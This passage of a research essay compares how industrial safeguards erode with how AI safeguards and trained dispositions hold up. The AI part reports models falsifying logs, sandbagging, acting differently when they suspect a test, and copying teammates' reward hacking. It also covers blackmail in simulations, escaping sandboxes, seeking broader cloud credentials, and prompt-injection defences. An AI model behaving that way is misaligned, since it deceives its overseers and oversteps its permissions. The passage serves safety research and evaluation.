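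Nobody with authority had a full picture of the site. The company legally responsible for it had no employees of its own, and its board met twice a year. Another company ran the depot, and contractors maintained the gauge and the switch. Auditors checked whether safety procedures existed, but not whether anyone followed them.

### Three explanations

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen gave an influential explanation of such accidents in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). An organisation has to avoid losing too much money, its staff have to avoid more work than they can manage, and both have to avoid accidents. Managers notice losses and press for efficiency, while staff notice overwork and look for easier methods. Neither group can see as clearly how close it is to an accident, so both pressures tend to push the work closer to one.

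Rasmussen thought that layers of safeguards make this harder to notice. If someone disables one layer while the others still work, nothing happens. A shortcut's safety may also depend on shortcuts that other people have taken elsewhere, which the person taking it cannot see. Bhopal fits this closely. The plant was losing money, and in 1983 managers made what Macleod calls savage cuts to staffing, maintenance and training. They then ran the plant for five months without refrigeration before anything went wrong.

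Buncefield illustrates workload pressure better than cost pressure. The judge who sentenced the companies said that cost cutting was not a major part of the prosecution's case, and blamed slackness and complacency. Rasmussen's account is also easier to apply after an accident than before one. It gives a reason to expect safeguards to weaken, but it doesn't show how fast they will weaken or when an inspector or a stubborn engineer will be enough to stop it.

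*The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, describes another way that safeguards weaken. It examines the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber rings sealed the joints in the shuttle's booster rockets. Hot gas was not supposed to damage them, but in 1981 a ring came back from a flight partly eroded. Engineers studied the damage, decided that the remaining margin was acceptable, and noted that a second ring would back up the first. More damage followed on later flights, and each safe return made the damage seem more normal. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

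The sticking gauge at Buncefield looks similar, since staff came to treat a fault in a critical device as routine. But the shuttle engineers recorded the damage, analysed it and discussed it at formal reviews, while hardly anyone at Buncefield wrote the faults down. Better records would have helped at Buncefield, but Vaughan's case shows that records are not enough if people keep revising what counts as acceptable. A limit set in advance, such as taking a tank out of use after its gauge has stuck twice, would be harder to revise.

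The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in 2004 that adding safeguards can weaken protection. He was writing about proposals to post more guards at nuclear sites. An extra guard might work for the attackers. Guards might also pay less attention because they expect their colleagues to catch what they miss, and managers who feel better protected might take greater risks.

Suppose one guard misses 10% of intruders. Two equally careful guards who fail independently would together miss only 1%. If each relaxes and starts to miss 20%, together they miss 4%, which is still better than one careful guard. Two guards become worse than one only if each misses more than about 32%, the square root of 10%. So if guards rely on each other, they will usually lose some of the benefit of a second guard, but not all of it, unless they become very careless or tend to miss the same intruders. Buncefield supports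 Sagan's argument to some extent, but the regulators described how much the site depended on each device, and did not show that anyone had neglected one because of the other.

### Inspections, test records and alarm counts

Accident reports give a biased picture of safeguards because investigators seldom visit plants where a neglected safeguard was never needed or a well-maintained one worked. Data from ordinary operation are a better guide to how common decay is.

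Between 2004 and 2007, HSE inspected oil and gas installations in British waters under Key Programme 3. Offshore Technology reports that inspectors visited 40% of the 250 platforms and that nearly 60% of installations fell short of the desired standard for the physical state of the plant. Blackmore (2008), in *Managing Major Hazard Risk with Ageing Installations*, puts the number inspected at more than 80 and concludes that one of the barriers against major accidents was degraded across the whole area.

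The history behind these results fits Rasmussen's explanation. According to Drilling Contractor, low oil prices in the 1990s led companies to cut staff. They then did less maintenance, and the condition of structures and equipment declined. HSE started the inspections because of rising concern about this decline and two deaths in 2002 that resulted directly from such failures.

According to HSE's *Analysis of inspection reports from Asset Integrity Key Programme 3*, teams of three inspectors graded each topic red, amber or green. They graded tests of individual items, such as emergency shutdown valves, separately. A platform could therefore get a poor grade for corrosion even if its valves worked, so the 60% figure is not a failure rate for safeguards. A single visit also can't show how a platform's condition has changed over time.

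Some evidence points the other way. In another article in Offshore Technology, an industry representative said that large leaks of oil and gas had fallen from 20 a year to four or five, although someone else in the same article thought that leaks were increasing. If the representative is right, large leaks became less likely even though platforms were in poor condition. The inspections may also have helped to reverse the decline in the platforms' condition. In SHP, the head of HSE's offshore division warned that "momentum must continue" if platforms were not to return to the unacceptable state of 2007. HSE (2025) credited a later programme, covering 13 operators, with major safety improvements, though it was judging its own work.

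Test and maintenance records give more direct evidence about individual devices. In the Norwegian records that Hauge and colleagues searched, about 16% of level sensors had dangerous hidden failures. Staff found and repaired these failures on different dates, so the figure doesn't mean that 16% of sensors were broken at any one time. Such records may make safeguards look better than they are, because they come from companies that test their equipment and write down the results. Test records would also have listed the disabled switch at Buncefield as a success.

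Some safeguards depend on a person noticing an alarm, and people can receive far more alarms than they can handle. In the last 11 minutes before a 1994 explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, two operators received 275 alarms. Better data come from hospitals. In 2014 Barbara Drew and colleagues published a count of every monitor alarm from 77 intensive-care beds over 31 days, which came to more than 2.5 million alarms from 461 patients. The researchers checked 12,671 alarms that signaled abnormal heart rhythms and found that about 89% were false.

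In a 2015 study, Christopher Bonafide and colleagues used video recordings of nurses at a children's hospital to test whether alarms that need no action slow the response to later ones. In intensive care, 87% of alarms needed no action, and on an ordinary ward 99% did not. The more of these alarms a nurse had received in the previous two hours, the longer the nurse took to respond to the next one. Workload may explain some of the delay, because nurses also get more alarms when they are busy. The study is still better evidence than an accident report, because the researchers observed ordinary shifts and measured response times directly.

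### Where layers have lasted

Safeguards do not always decay. In aviation, Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that a passenger's risk of dying fell from one in 350,000 per boarding in 1968–1977 to about one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Hendershot, who favours removing hazards, acknowledged that layered protection has greatly improved the chemical industry's safety record.

Nuclear power also depends on layers of protection and has had few severe accidents, but their small number makes the record harder to interpret. In 2011 a single tsunami disabled several layers at Fukushima in Japan.

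Both industries set limits in advance on how long people may continue without a safeguard. If one of two emergency cooling systems at an American nuclear plant is out of service, for example, operators typically have 72 hours to restore it or begin shutting down the reactor. Airlines have a list of which equipment may be broken when an aircraft takes off, and for how long. A similar rule at Bhopal would have required managers to choose within days between repairing the refrigeration and getting rid of the MIC.

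Both industries also try to learn from small failures. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system through which American pilots and others can report mistakes and near misses. Hendershot recommends that designers respond to a near miss by first asking whether they can eliminate the hazard, and only then whether they can reduce the damage it might do. Under such a system, the Buncefield site would have had 14 opportunities to act on problems with its gauge.

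Inspectors need enough time and independence to discover what people actually do. The American nuclear regulator stations its own inspectors permanently at power plants, whereas an inspector in Bhopal's state had to visit more than 400 factories a year by public transport. Plants also need to review changes, because a change to one part of a plant can disable a safeguard elsewhere. The National Research Council describes how, after Bhopal, the United States required plants with highly hazardous chemicals to review changes, maintain critical equipment and investigate near misses.

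It is hard to say how much each practice contributes, because these industries adopted several while also improving their equipment. Aviation also has the advantage of frequent practice. Ayres and Rohatgi argue that people learn caution mainly from accidents they have experienced, and rarely take enough care over larger ones they have not experienced. Airlines make millions of flights a year, so they have many small failures to learn from. Operators of a chemical tank that might fail catastrophically once in a century get very little experience of failure.

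These practices also do not stop decay completely. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure.

Union Carbide's plant in Institute, West Virginia, shows the danger of relying on a company's confidence in its safeguards. The plant had handled MIC for 18 years. It kept the chemical cold and had a scrubber with almost three times the capacity of the one at Bhopal. In 1985 a vice-president of the company said of a disaster like Bhopal, "it can't happen here". Later that year the plant released a different toxic chemical, and about 100 people went to hospital.

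### When safeguards erode

The evidence suggests six conditions that make a safeguard more likely to erode. Some have much better support than others.

| Condition | Main evidence | Support |
|---|---|---|
| It is silent when broken | Buncefield's switch; hidden failures in Norwegian sensors; the mathematics of untested devices | Strong |
| It depends on attention | Slower responses by nurses after many needless alarms; the Texaco explosion | Strong for alarms, weaker for other checks |
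| It is costly to the user | Refrigeration at Bhopal; maintenance cuts offshore | Moderate, since cost was not a main factor at Buncefield |
| It is rarely needed | Bhopal's scrubber and flare; Rasmussen's argument | Moderate, but without a direct comparison with safeguards in frequent use |
| It is easy to bypass | Bhopal's disconnected alarm; Buncefield's unlocked lever | Limited to individual cases |
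| Nobody owns it | Divided responsibility at Buncefield | Limited, and easy to find after any accident |

A safeguard can erode without meeting all six conditions. The manual at Bhopal called for refrigeration to run continuously, not just in rare emergencies, and anyone who checked the temperature could have known it was off. Managers still left it off for five months, because running it cost money and nothing had yet gone wrong without it. The switch at Buncefield cost almost nothing to keep in working order. It failed because hardly anyone understood it, and nobody could tell it was broken until the tank overflowed.

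## Experiments on trained dispositions

A trained disposition can fail without any visible sign, as the level switch at Buncefield did. Nobody can tell by inspecting a model whether it will follow a rule, so developers test it in many situations and count how often it does. A disposition is more durable than a switch in one respect, because a finished model's weights do not change from one task to the next. But the model's behaviour can still get worse if someone trains it further or if it encounters a situation unlike those in the tests.

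### Training against covert rule-breaking

In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, worked on training models not to break rules and hide it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, used tests from this line of work to compare two versions of the model o3. One was from late in its capability training, when reinforcement learning had rewarded it for solving hard problems. The other was the version that OpenAI released after alignment training.

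Each test gives the model an opportunity to deceive someone. In one, the model is strongly pushed towards a goal and has recorded values above a permitted limit. It can falsify the log to avoid a penalty. In another, it gets an impossible programming task and can claim to have completed it. In a test of "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, the model learns that a high score on some questions will stop its developers from deploying it, and can answer badly on purpose.

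The researchers also counted how often the model's written reasoning turned to who might be grading or watching it. They call this metagaming.

| Test | Metagaming, before and after | Misaligned actions, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Impossible programming task | 62.1% → 58.3% | not given |
| Sandbagging | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

Log falsification became far less common, which is good evidence that training can change what a model does in a situation where it used to misbehave almost every time. Sandbagging, however, became about six times as common. Because the comparison is between two stages of one model, it cannot separate the effect of alignment training from the effects of anything else OpenAI did in between.

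It is also unclear whether the model learned to be honest about logs or still thinks about graders and has stopped writing those thoughts down. Schoen and Nitishinskaya were still looking for a way to tell, which is difficult because a model can earn the same reward in alignment training by caring about the rules or by working out what the graders want. The two kinds of model would behave differently only where they thought nobody was grading.

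A disposition is more useful if it carries over to situations that look nothing like the training. *SIGMA* (2026) tested this by training models on dilemmas in conversations of one question and one answer, then running them as agents. On the Agentic Misalignment test, the average rate of misaligned behaviour fell from 79.1% to 3.8% when the models learned from example answers, and to 9.0% in a version that used reinforcement learning. Deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written rules before it answers, lowered the rate to 11.6%, and STAR-1, a carefully chosen set of safety examples, lowered it to 27.2%. Written rules worked best when they were balanced and came with explanations.

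After Claude 4 models chose blackmail in simulated companies, Anthropic also tried teaching models the reasons behind values. It trained them on documents that discuss values at length, which is hard to do in chat examples. It later reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. But when its researchers explored other simulated workplaces, they found agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript. The training did not necessarily cause these failures, which may not have been tested for before. Still, they mean that a large improvement on a well-known test is weaker evidence about other situations than its size suggests.

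### What a low rate establishes

In November 2026 Anthropic published results from testing Claude Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what an agent can reach. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5 and 3.3% for Opus 5.5. A test in a weak sandbox is better evidence of whether a model will use an opening than of whether it can make one.

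The newer model is a much better choice for running an agent in a leaky environment. Still, a 3.1% breach rate is not low for scenarios an agent might meet often. If each scenario independently carried that risk, an agent that met 22 of them would have about a 50% chance of at least one breach.

The average also doesn't show how the failures are spread across scenarios. Mythos 5.2 might go outside the sandbox about once in every 32 attempts whatever the scenario, or it might do so every time in a few scenarios and never in the rest. In the second case, a user whose work resembled one of those few scenarios would get no benefit from the low average, but developers would have a better chance of fixing the problem because they could reproduce it.

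Testers often see no failures at all, and it is tempting to read that as a rate of zero. Suppose a model fails with probability p on each of n independent trials. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still produce a clean record at least 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p when p is small. So a clean record in n trials leaves an upper bound of about 3/n at 95% confidence.

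Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 84 trials in which Claude Opus 5.5 could copy a teammate's cheating on a programming problem. The model reported the problem honestly every time. The true failure rate in that setting could still be as high as about 3.6% (3/84, the approximate 95% upper bound). Showing that failures happen less than once in 10,000 tasks would take about 30,000 trials without a failure, and a company that ran a million tasks at that rate could still expect 100 failures.

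The trials also have to be independent. In another of Vaid's experiments, agents worked in 12 networks where they could see their neighbours' code, and on one problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule. If each agent counts as a separate trial, the bound is about 0.1%. If agents in the same network behave so alike that each network is really a single trial, the bound is 22%. The right figure is somewhere in between, and we can't work it out from the number of agents alone.

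Refusals also complicate the count. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants. They confirmed no cases of sabotage, but two of the models frequently refused to engage. Refused tasks should not count towards n, because a model that declines a task has had no chance to sabotage it.

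Very low rates in real use have the same limits. In its system card for Mythos 5.1, a document that reports the model's tests, Anthropic described a class of unwanted actions that occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. An outside tester still saw the model exploit a weakness in a sandbox to read files it should not have reached. These results are compatible. A rate of one in 10,000 would still mean 100 such actions per million outputs, and the tester may have created situations that ordinary users rarely do.

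More trials cannot make up for leaving a kind of situation out of a test. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving the company's staff limited access to a model that could work alone for very long periods. The model misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had not captured, and the company paused access. Its models had also been worse at remembering instructions on long runs until it trained them specifically to do so. A test made up of short tasks could have tightly bounded the rate of misbehavior on those tasks without measuring the rate on long runs.

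### Evaluation awareness

All these calculations assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. The main threat to that assumption is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be in a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

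Considering the possibility is not the same as acting on it, but the figure shows how much could be hidden. Write a for the share of tests in which a model suspects a test, and r₁ and r₂ for its rates of misbehaviour when it does and does not suspect one. The rate that testers see is

a·r₁ + (1 − a)·r₂

Suppose the 96% also applied to Anthropic's sandbox test. The observed 3.1% could then come from a model that misbehaves at that rate whatever it suspects, or from one that never misbehaves when it suspects a test but does so 78% of the time otherwise (0.031 ÷ 0.04). The second model seems unlikely, but the average alone can't rule it out.

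The important question, then, is how much a model's behaviour changes when it suspects a test. In the LessWrong forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) criticises the Mythos 5.2 system card for including little about this. Anthropic used researchers' tools to examine the model's internal activity, and a judge model concluded that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. These figures show that awareness influenced many choices, but not whether it made them better or worse, or by how much.

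A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards (Mowshowitz 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). In an environment that tempted it to take a forbidden shortcut, Fable 5.2 took one in 34% of runs (peralice 2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*). Adding one line stating that the environment was "part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour" reduced this to 7%. The same line made almost no difference for Fable 5.1 (57% against 53%).

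The work took a few days and covered one environment, which peralice chose because it seemed likely to be revealing. If awareness had lowered the Mythos 5.2 sandbox rate by the same factor of five, the rate without awareness would be about 15%. That would still be well below the 39% for Mythos 5, so the improvement is probably real, but it would be much smaller than it looks.

OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) reports a gap in the opposite direction. It compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable situations in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. The gaps were largest in the models that most often misstated the test's purpose. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the correct objective raised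 its score substantially, and telling it an incorrect one lowered it.

These results are more compatible than they first appear, because evaluation awareness can make a model look better or worse than it is. In an added line, peralice told Fable 5.2 that the benchmark measured its behaviour, which nearly revealed the objective. A model may show more restraint than usual if it correctly guesses that testers want to see restraint, and less if it thinks they want the task finished by any means. Testers therefore need to know what the model thinks they want.

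Evaluators often can't tell from a model's writing whether it knows it is being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that in AISI's testing, the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 could correctly identify tests 80% of the time but disclosed that awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. Ordinary capability training can strengthen the tendency to suspect a test. During o3's capability training, which included no alignment tests, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it was probably being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. Thinking about how its work will be graded helps a model score well, so developers may produce more of this thinking whenever they train hard for capability.

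One remedy is to make tests more like real use. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* takes real conversations, with identifying details removed, and tests how a new model responds to them. This gives the model fewer clues that it is being tested, but the conversations come from people using an earlier model, so they can't include requests that people would make only of a more capable one.

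Bad behaviour in a test is worth taking seriously even when the model says it thinks the situation is simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated a test in which Mythos 5 had tried to attack real people's systems. The model often gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it told the researchers, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

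### Whether dispositions survive further training

Developers and their customers often train a finished model further to make it better at a particular job. This can damage the model's dispositions. The most striking evidence is emergent misalignment, in which a model misbehaves broadly after narrow training. *ClawSafety* (2026) summarises the work of Betley and colleagues, who demonstrated the effect in *Nature*.

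In one experiment in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), researchers trained Llama-3.3-70B, a model whose weights anyone can download, on risky financial data. Its rate of misaligned answers rose from zero to 40.7%, and its score on an honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. The researchers then pushed the model's internal activity in a direction associated with honesty. This more than restored its honesty score, but between 21% and 24% of its answers were still misaligned.

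Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that some test questions bring out much more misalignment than others. The model's internal activity on a question before the narrow training helped predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards. Testers might eventually be able to use this to choose their questions. Until then, a short list of questions could easily miss the worst of the change.

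Other kinds of further training do much less harm. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, found that safety training persisted when later training rewarded agents for being helpful. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which some gains in alignment lasted through later reinforcement learning. Its own experiments, which rewarded models for beneficial traits, gave evidence that the improvement carries over to other contexts. Schoen and Nitishinskaya looked for signs of emergent misalignment in o3 after its capability training and found none. However, *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL, But Direction Depends on Environment Design* (2026) reports that earlier safety training can make later misalignment better or worse, depending on the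 environment of the later training.

Further training can erode a model's trained dispositions, but not steadily and not in every case. Most examples of severe damage involve data that teaches something bad, which a careful developer can often recognise and leave out. A customer who trains a model on a company's old records may be less careful. Because test results apply only to the version tested, the sensible precaution is to treat every modification as a possible loss of protection and test the model again, as chemical plants should when they change their equipment.

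### Whether dispositions hold among other agents

A model can behave much worse without further training, as Vaid's experiments on about 20,000 agents show most clearly. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would fail. An agent could honestly submit correct code anyway or report the fault. Writing code just to pass the faulty test counted as cheating, and the instructions forbade it.

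When agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Other agents worked in teams with a shared file that listed what teammates had submitted and whether it had been accepted. Of those that saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Vaid also found that a single accepted cheat in the file, compared with none, raised the share of agents that cheated from 9% to 86% with gpt-4.1 and from 17% to 58% with gpt-5.6-terra.

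In the first round, before there was anything in the file to copy, a third of agents cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team's instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Agents working alone with that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents with an empty file and without the sentence cheated in 4 of 68.

Catching the cheats gave limited protection. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw them went on to cheat. Vaid suggests that agents learn from the "accepted" label on a cheat what the system tolerates, and from its code how to pass a test that honest work always fails. Agents that see a rejected cheat can still learn the method from its code.

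Agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on 70% of new problems within the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that had not. This resembles the normalisation of deviance that Vaughan described at NASA, but agents can recover more easily than organisations. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, most of the difference disappeared (39% against 32%). Warnings also reduced cheating. With one cheater in the team, 61 of 80 agents cheated if nobody objected, 12 did after one honest warning, and 2 did after two. However, after the system had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

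The experiments all used programming problems with one faulty test, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat, so they are weak evidence of how often cheating would start by itself in real work. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, so they also don't show that every model is this easily influenced. Nor do they support strong conclusions about which company trains better dispositions, since Vaid notes that another group found Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did.

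Teams of agents can also do worse than single agents when nobody cheats. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, each with a project manager and eight programmers. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient, but it could not do both. With 28 cases among 100 test patients, it had to treat at least 27 of them at $4,000 each, which brings the average to at least $1,080 a patient.

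Agents therefore had to choose between the goals, and teams chose safety less often than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught by teams' programs was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by single agents' programs. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and about 5 for the older Opus 4.1. More capable models did not always have larger gaps, however. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A good result for one agent, or for a team on one task, did not reliably predict how another team would perform.

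Much of the gap on the sepsis task seems to come from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program and less likely to fix any danger they found. Across the five Claude models in the study, single agents scored about 24 points higher than teams. When the researchers controlled for whether anyone had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to about 4 points. This explanation fit the news task less well.

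Sagan feared the same effect from extra guards at nuclear sites. Adding reviewers to the AI teams did not reliably help, even when the reviewers' instructions were about safety. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of the whole system's safety, with authority to change anyone's work, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements first. Srinivasan and colleagues restored the better behaviour by changing how the agents were organised, without retraining the models, so how far a trained disposition can be relied on depends partly on system design.

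More trials of the usual kind would not have revealed either problem. Another thousand runs of gpt-5.6-luna working alone would have made the 7% figure more precise without revealing the 94%. A disposition that appears only under a rare condition is even harder to find. Suppose a model always misbehaves under a condition that occurs in one of every 10,000 tasks. A test of 1,000 randomly chosen ordinary tasks has less than a 10% chance of including that condition. And if the model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, testers could create the right condition and still see no misbehavior.

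## Tests of designs that limit what an AI system can do

A limit on what an AI system can do applies even in the rare conditions that tests of how it tends to behave miss. Designers can withhold tools and data from the system, the knowledge it would need to cause a particular kind of harm, or the ability to act at all. Each choice makes the system less useful in some way and still requires people to trust something.

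### Sandboxes and narrow credentials

A sandbox runs an agent's commands in an isolated part of a computer, with its own files and either no network access or access to only a short list of addresses. A narrow credential is a password or token that permits only certain operations on certain resources, often for a limited time. Agents usually need both limits. A sandboxed agent can still do damage through any service whose token it holds, and a narrow token gives little protection if the agent can search for a broader one, as the agent in Anthropic's log could.

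The drawbacks of these limits are mostly inconveniences. An agent without a network connection can't download a code library or read the latest documentation, and someone has to step in when a task needs more access. People also have to trust the software that isolates the agent, the service that checks its token, and whoever chose the settings.

Designs that limit what an AI system can do sometimes fail. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI, escaped a test sandbox in August 2026 and looked for a benchmark's answers online. One incident isn't enough to estimate a failure rate.

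A credential's scope also depends on its issuer, so credentials don't really limit an agent that can create them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data. Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control of the cloud account, and Anthropic's classifier stopped it. It would be safer to let such an agent assign only roles from a fixed list, so that preventing excessive access doesn't depend on the classifier.

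### Withdrawing tools after an agent reads untrusted text

A system can also reduce an agent's access during a task. Suppose an agent has a user's account number and can fetch web pages, and the user asks it to summarise an email. If the email contains a prompt injection, the agent might use the web tool to send the number to an outsider. The agent doesn't need the web to summarise an email, so the system can remove web access as soon as the agent opens the email.

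Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, proved that this kind of design works under certain conditions, and checked the proofs by computer. A proof covers every case that meets its assumptions, whereas a test can only put a bound on the failure rate. Dongol compares the agent with an imaginary one that has the same plan and restrictions, but whose model never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is secure if an attacker can learn nothing from it beyond what they could have learned from the imaginary one. This definition allows intended disclosures. If the user wants the agent to send their calendar to anyone who requests a meeting, sending it to an attacker who does so isn't a breach, because the imaginary agent would have sent it too.

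By the time the agent first reads untrusted text, the system must have withdrawn every tool that an injection could use, and it must never give them back. If it withdraws a tool only after the agent has read the text, the agent can leak whatever it already had in memory. The main theorem also assumes that each injection triggers only one action.

Dongol also examined agents that need a person's approval to send a message. If the person approves only the use of the sending tool, an injection can use that approval to send something else. Approving the exact text prevents this, but an attacker who can see when the message is sent may still be able to work out whether a piece of private data is identical to that text.

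Withdrawing tools makes some tasks impossible, such as replying to an email after reading it. Dongol's definition doesn't account for this, so a system that blocks every action would pass. The proofs also assume a trustworthy plan that is fixed before the agent reads anything untrusted, so they don't apply to agents whose model chooses each action as it goes along. They cover leaks but not other damage, such as deleted files.

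### Separating the plan from untrusted data

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes CaMeL, a design that lets an agent act after reading untrusted text by keeping that text away from the model that decides what to do. If a user asks the agent to email the budget to the person named in some meeting notes, the agent can find the name in the notes, but the model that decides what to do never sees them.

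1. A planning model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program: open the notes, find the person's address, open the budget, and send it to that address.
2. An ordinary piece of software runs the program. It stores the notes in a variable, and the planning model never sees what the variable contains.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the notes and returns an address.
4. The software labels each value with where it came from and who may read it. Anything computed from several values inherits the restrictions on all of them.
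5. Before each action, the software checks the labels against a policy. Here it might send the budget only to someone who is already allowed to read it. Otherwise it blocks the action or asks the user.

Because the program already exists, a hidden instruction in the notes cannot add a step, but it could still make the second model return the wrong address. The check in step 5 then prevents a leak if the labels are right and the person at that address isn't allowed to read the budget.

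*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) explains how the labels combine. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both. This can be stricter than necessary, since the summary might contain only information that Ann or Dan could already see, but the software doesn't have to judge what the summary says.

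CaMeL still requires people to trust the user, the planning model and the tools, so it defends against prompt injection but not against the other reasons an agent does harm. If a user asked a CaMeL agent to "clean up old branches", the planning model could misread the request and write a program that deletes branches on the shared server. The usual policy for such an action requires only that the decision came from trusted information, so the system would allow the deletion if it also treated the server's list of branches as trusted. A misaligned planning model could write a harmful program in the same way.

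### The cost in completed tasks

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, and an undefended system completed 84%. Kolluri and colleagues put the loss from designs of this kind at up to 30% on the same benchmark. Part of the loss is hard to avoid because CaMeL's plan can't depend on what the agent reads, so an agent can't simply carry out a to-do list that arrives by email.

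Some of the measured loss also comes from an uneven comparison. Kolluri and colleagues point out that earlier studies counted only the tasks a protected agent finished without breaking its policy, but compared it with an undefended agent that could take any action, as if a person approved everything it did. A fairer measure is the share of tasks an agent completes with at most k requests for approval. An agent needs to ask less often if its policy can be used to show that most actions are safe than if it asks before every important action.

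The protection looks considerably better on this measure. Simple labelling reduced approvals on AgentDojo by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the share of completed tasks. The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, then built an agent, Prudentia, on top of an earlier design, FIDES. FIDES lets the planning model read untrusted text if necessary, but restricts what it can do afterwards. Prudentia also tells the planning model what the policies are, so it can avoid breaking them. Prudentia completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES without human help, and reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.9.

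Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of text. If an email lists ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. This is convenient, but it again relies on trusting a person. If the user endorses an email without spotting a hidden instruction, every later action that relies on that email loses its protection. Anthropic's own study found that people approving commands miss most of the dangerous ones.

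*PlanGuard* (2026) describes another version of the idea, a system that compares an agent's actions with a plan from a model that never sees outside text. No attack in the InjecAgent benchmark succeeded against it, and it rarely blocked legitimate actions. But the benchmark's attacks are fixed, and Dongol cites work in which attackers who adapted to their target got past twelve recent defences. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that the published defences reduce the risk of prompt injection but do not solve it in general. It reaches this conclusion partly because the studies used different agents, attacks and definitions of success.

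The stronger evidence for CaMeL and similar designs comes from how they work rather than from test results. Even if no attacks succeeded in testing, a new one may, but the attacker cannot change the program, however cleverly the attack is written. The remaining weak points are the labels, the policies and the planning model.

### Withholding knowledge

Developers can also try to keep a model from learning something dangerous. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this for knowledge relevant to biological weapons, using harmless questions on related topics as a stand-in. They removed documents from the training data, then trained models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

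The researchers filtered the training data in two stages. A simple program kept every document with fewer than two terms from a list, which was more than 90% of them. A small classifier then identified which of the remaining documents to remove. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. In a stricter version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document with at least two listed terms, or about 8% of the training data.

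The filtered models did no better than chance on questions without answer choices to compare. The researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities, though they warn that removing so much data might have effects that standard benchmarks don't measure.

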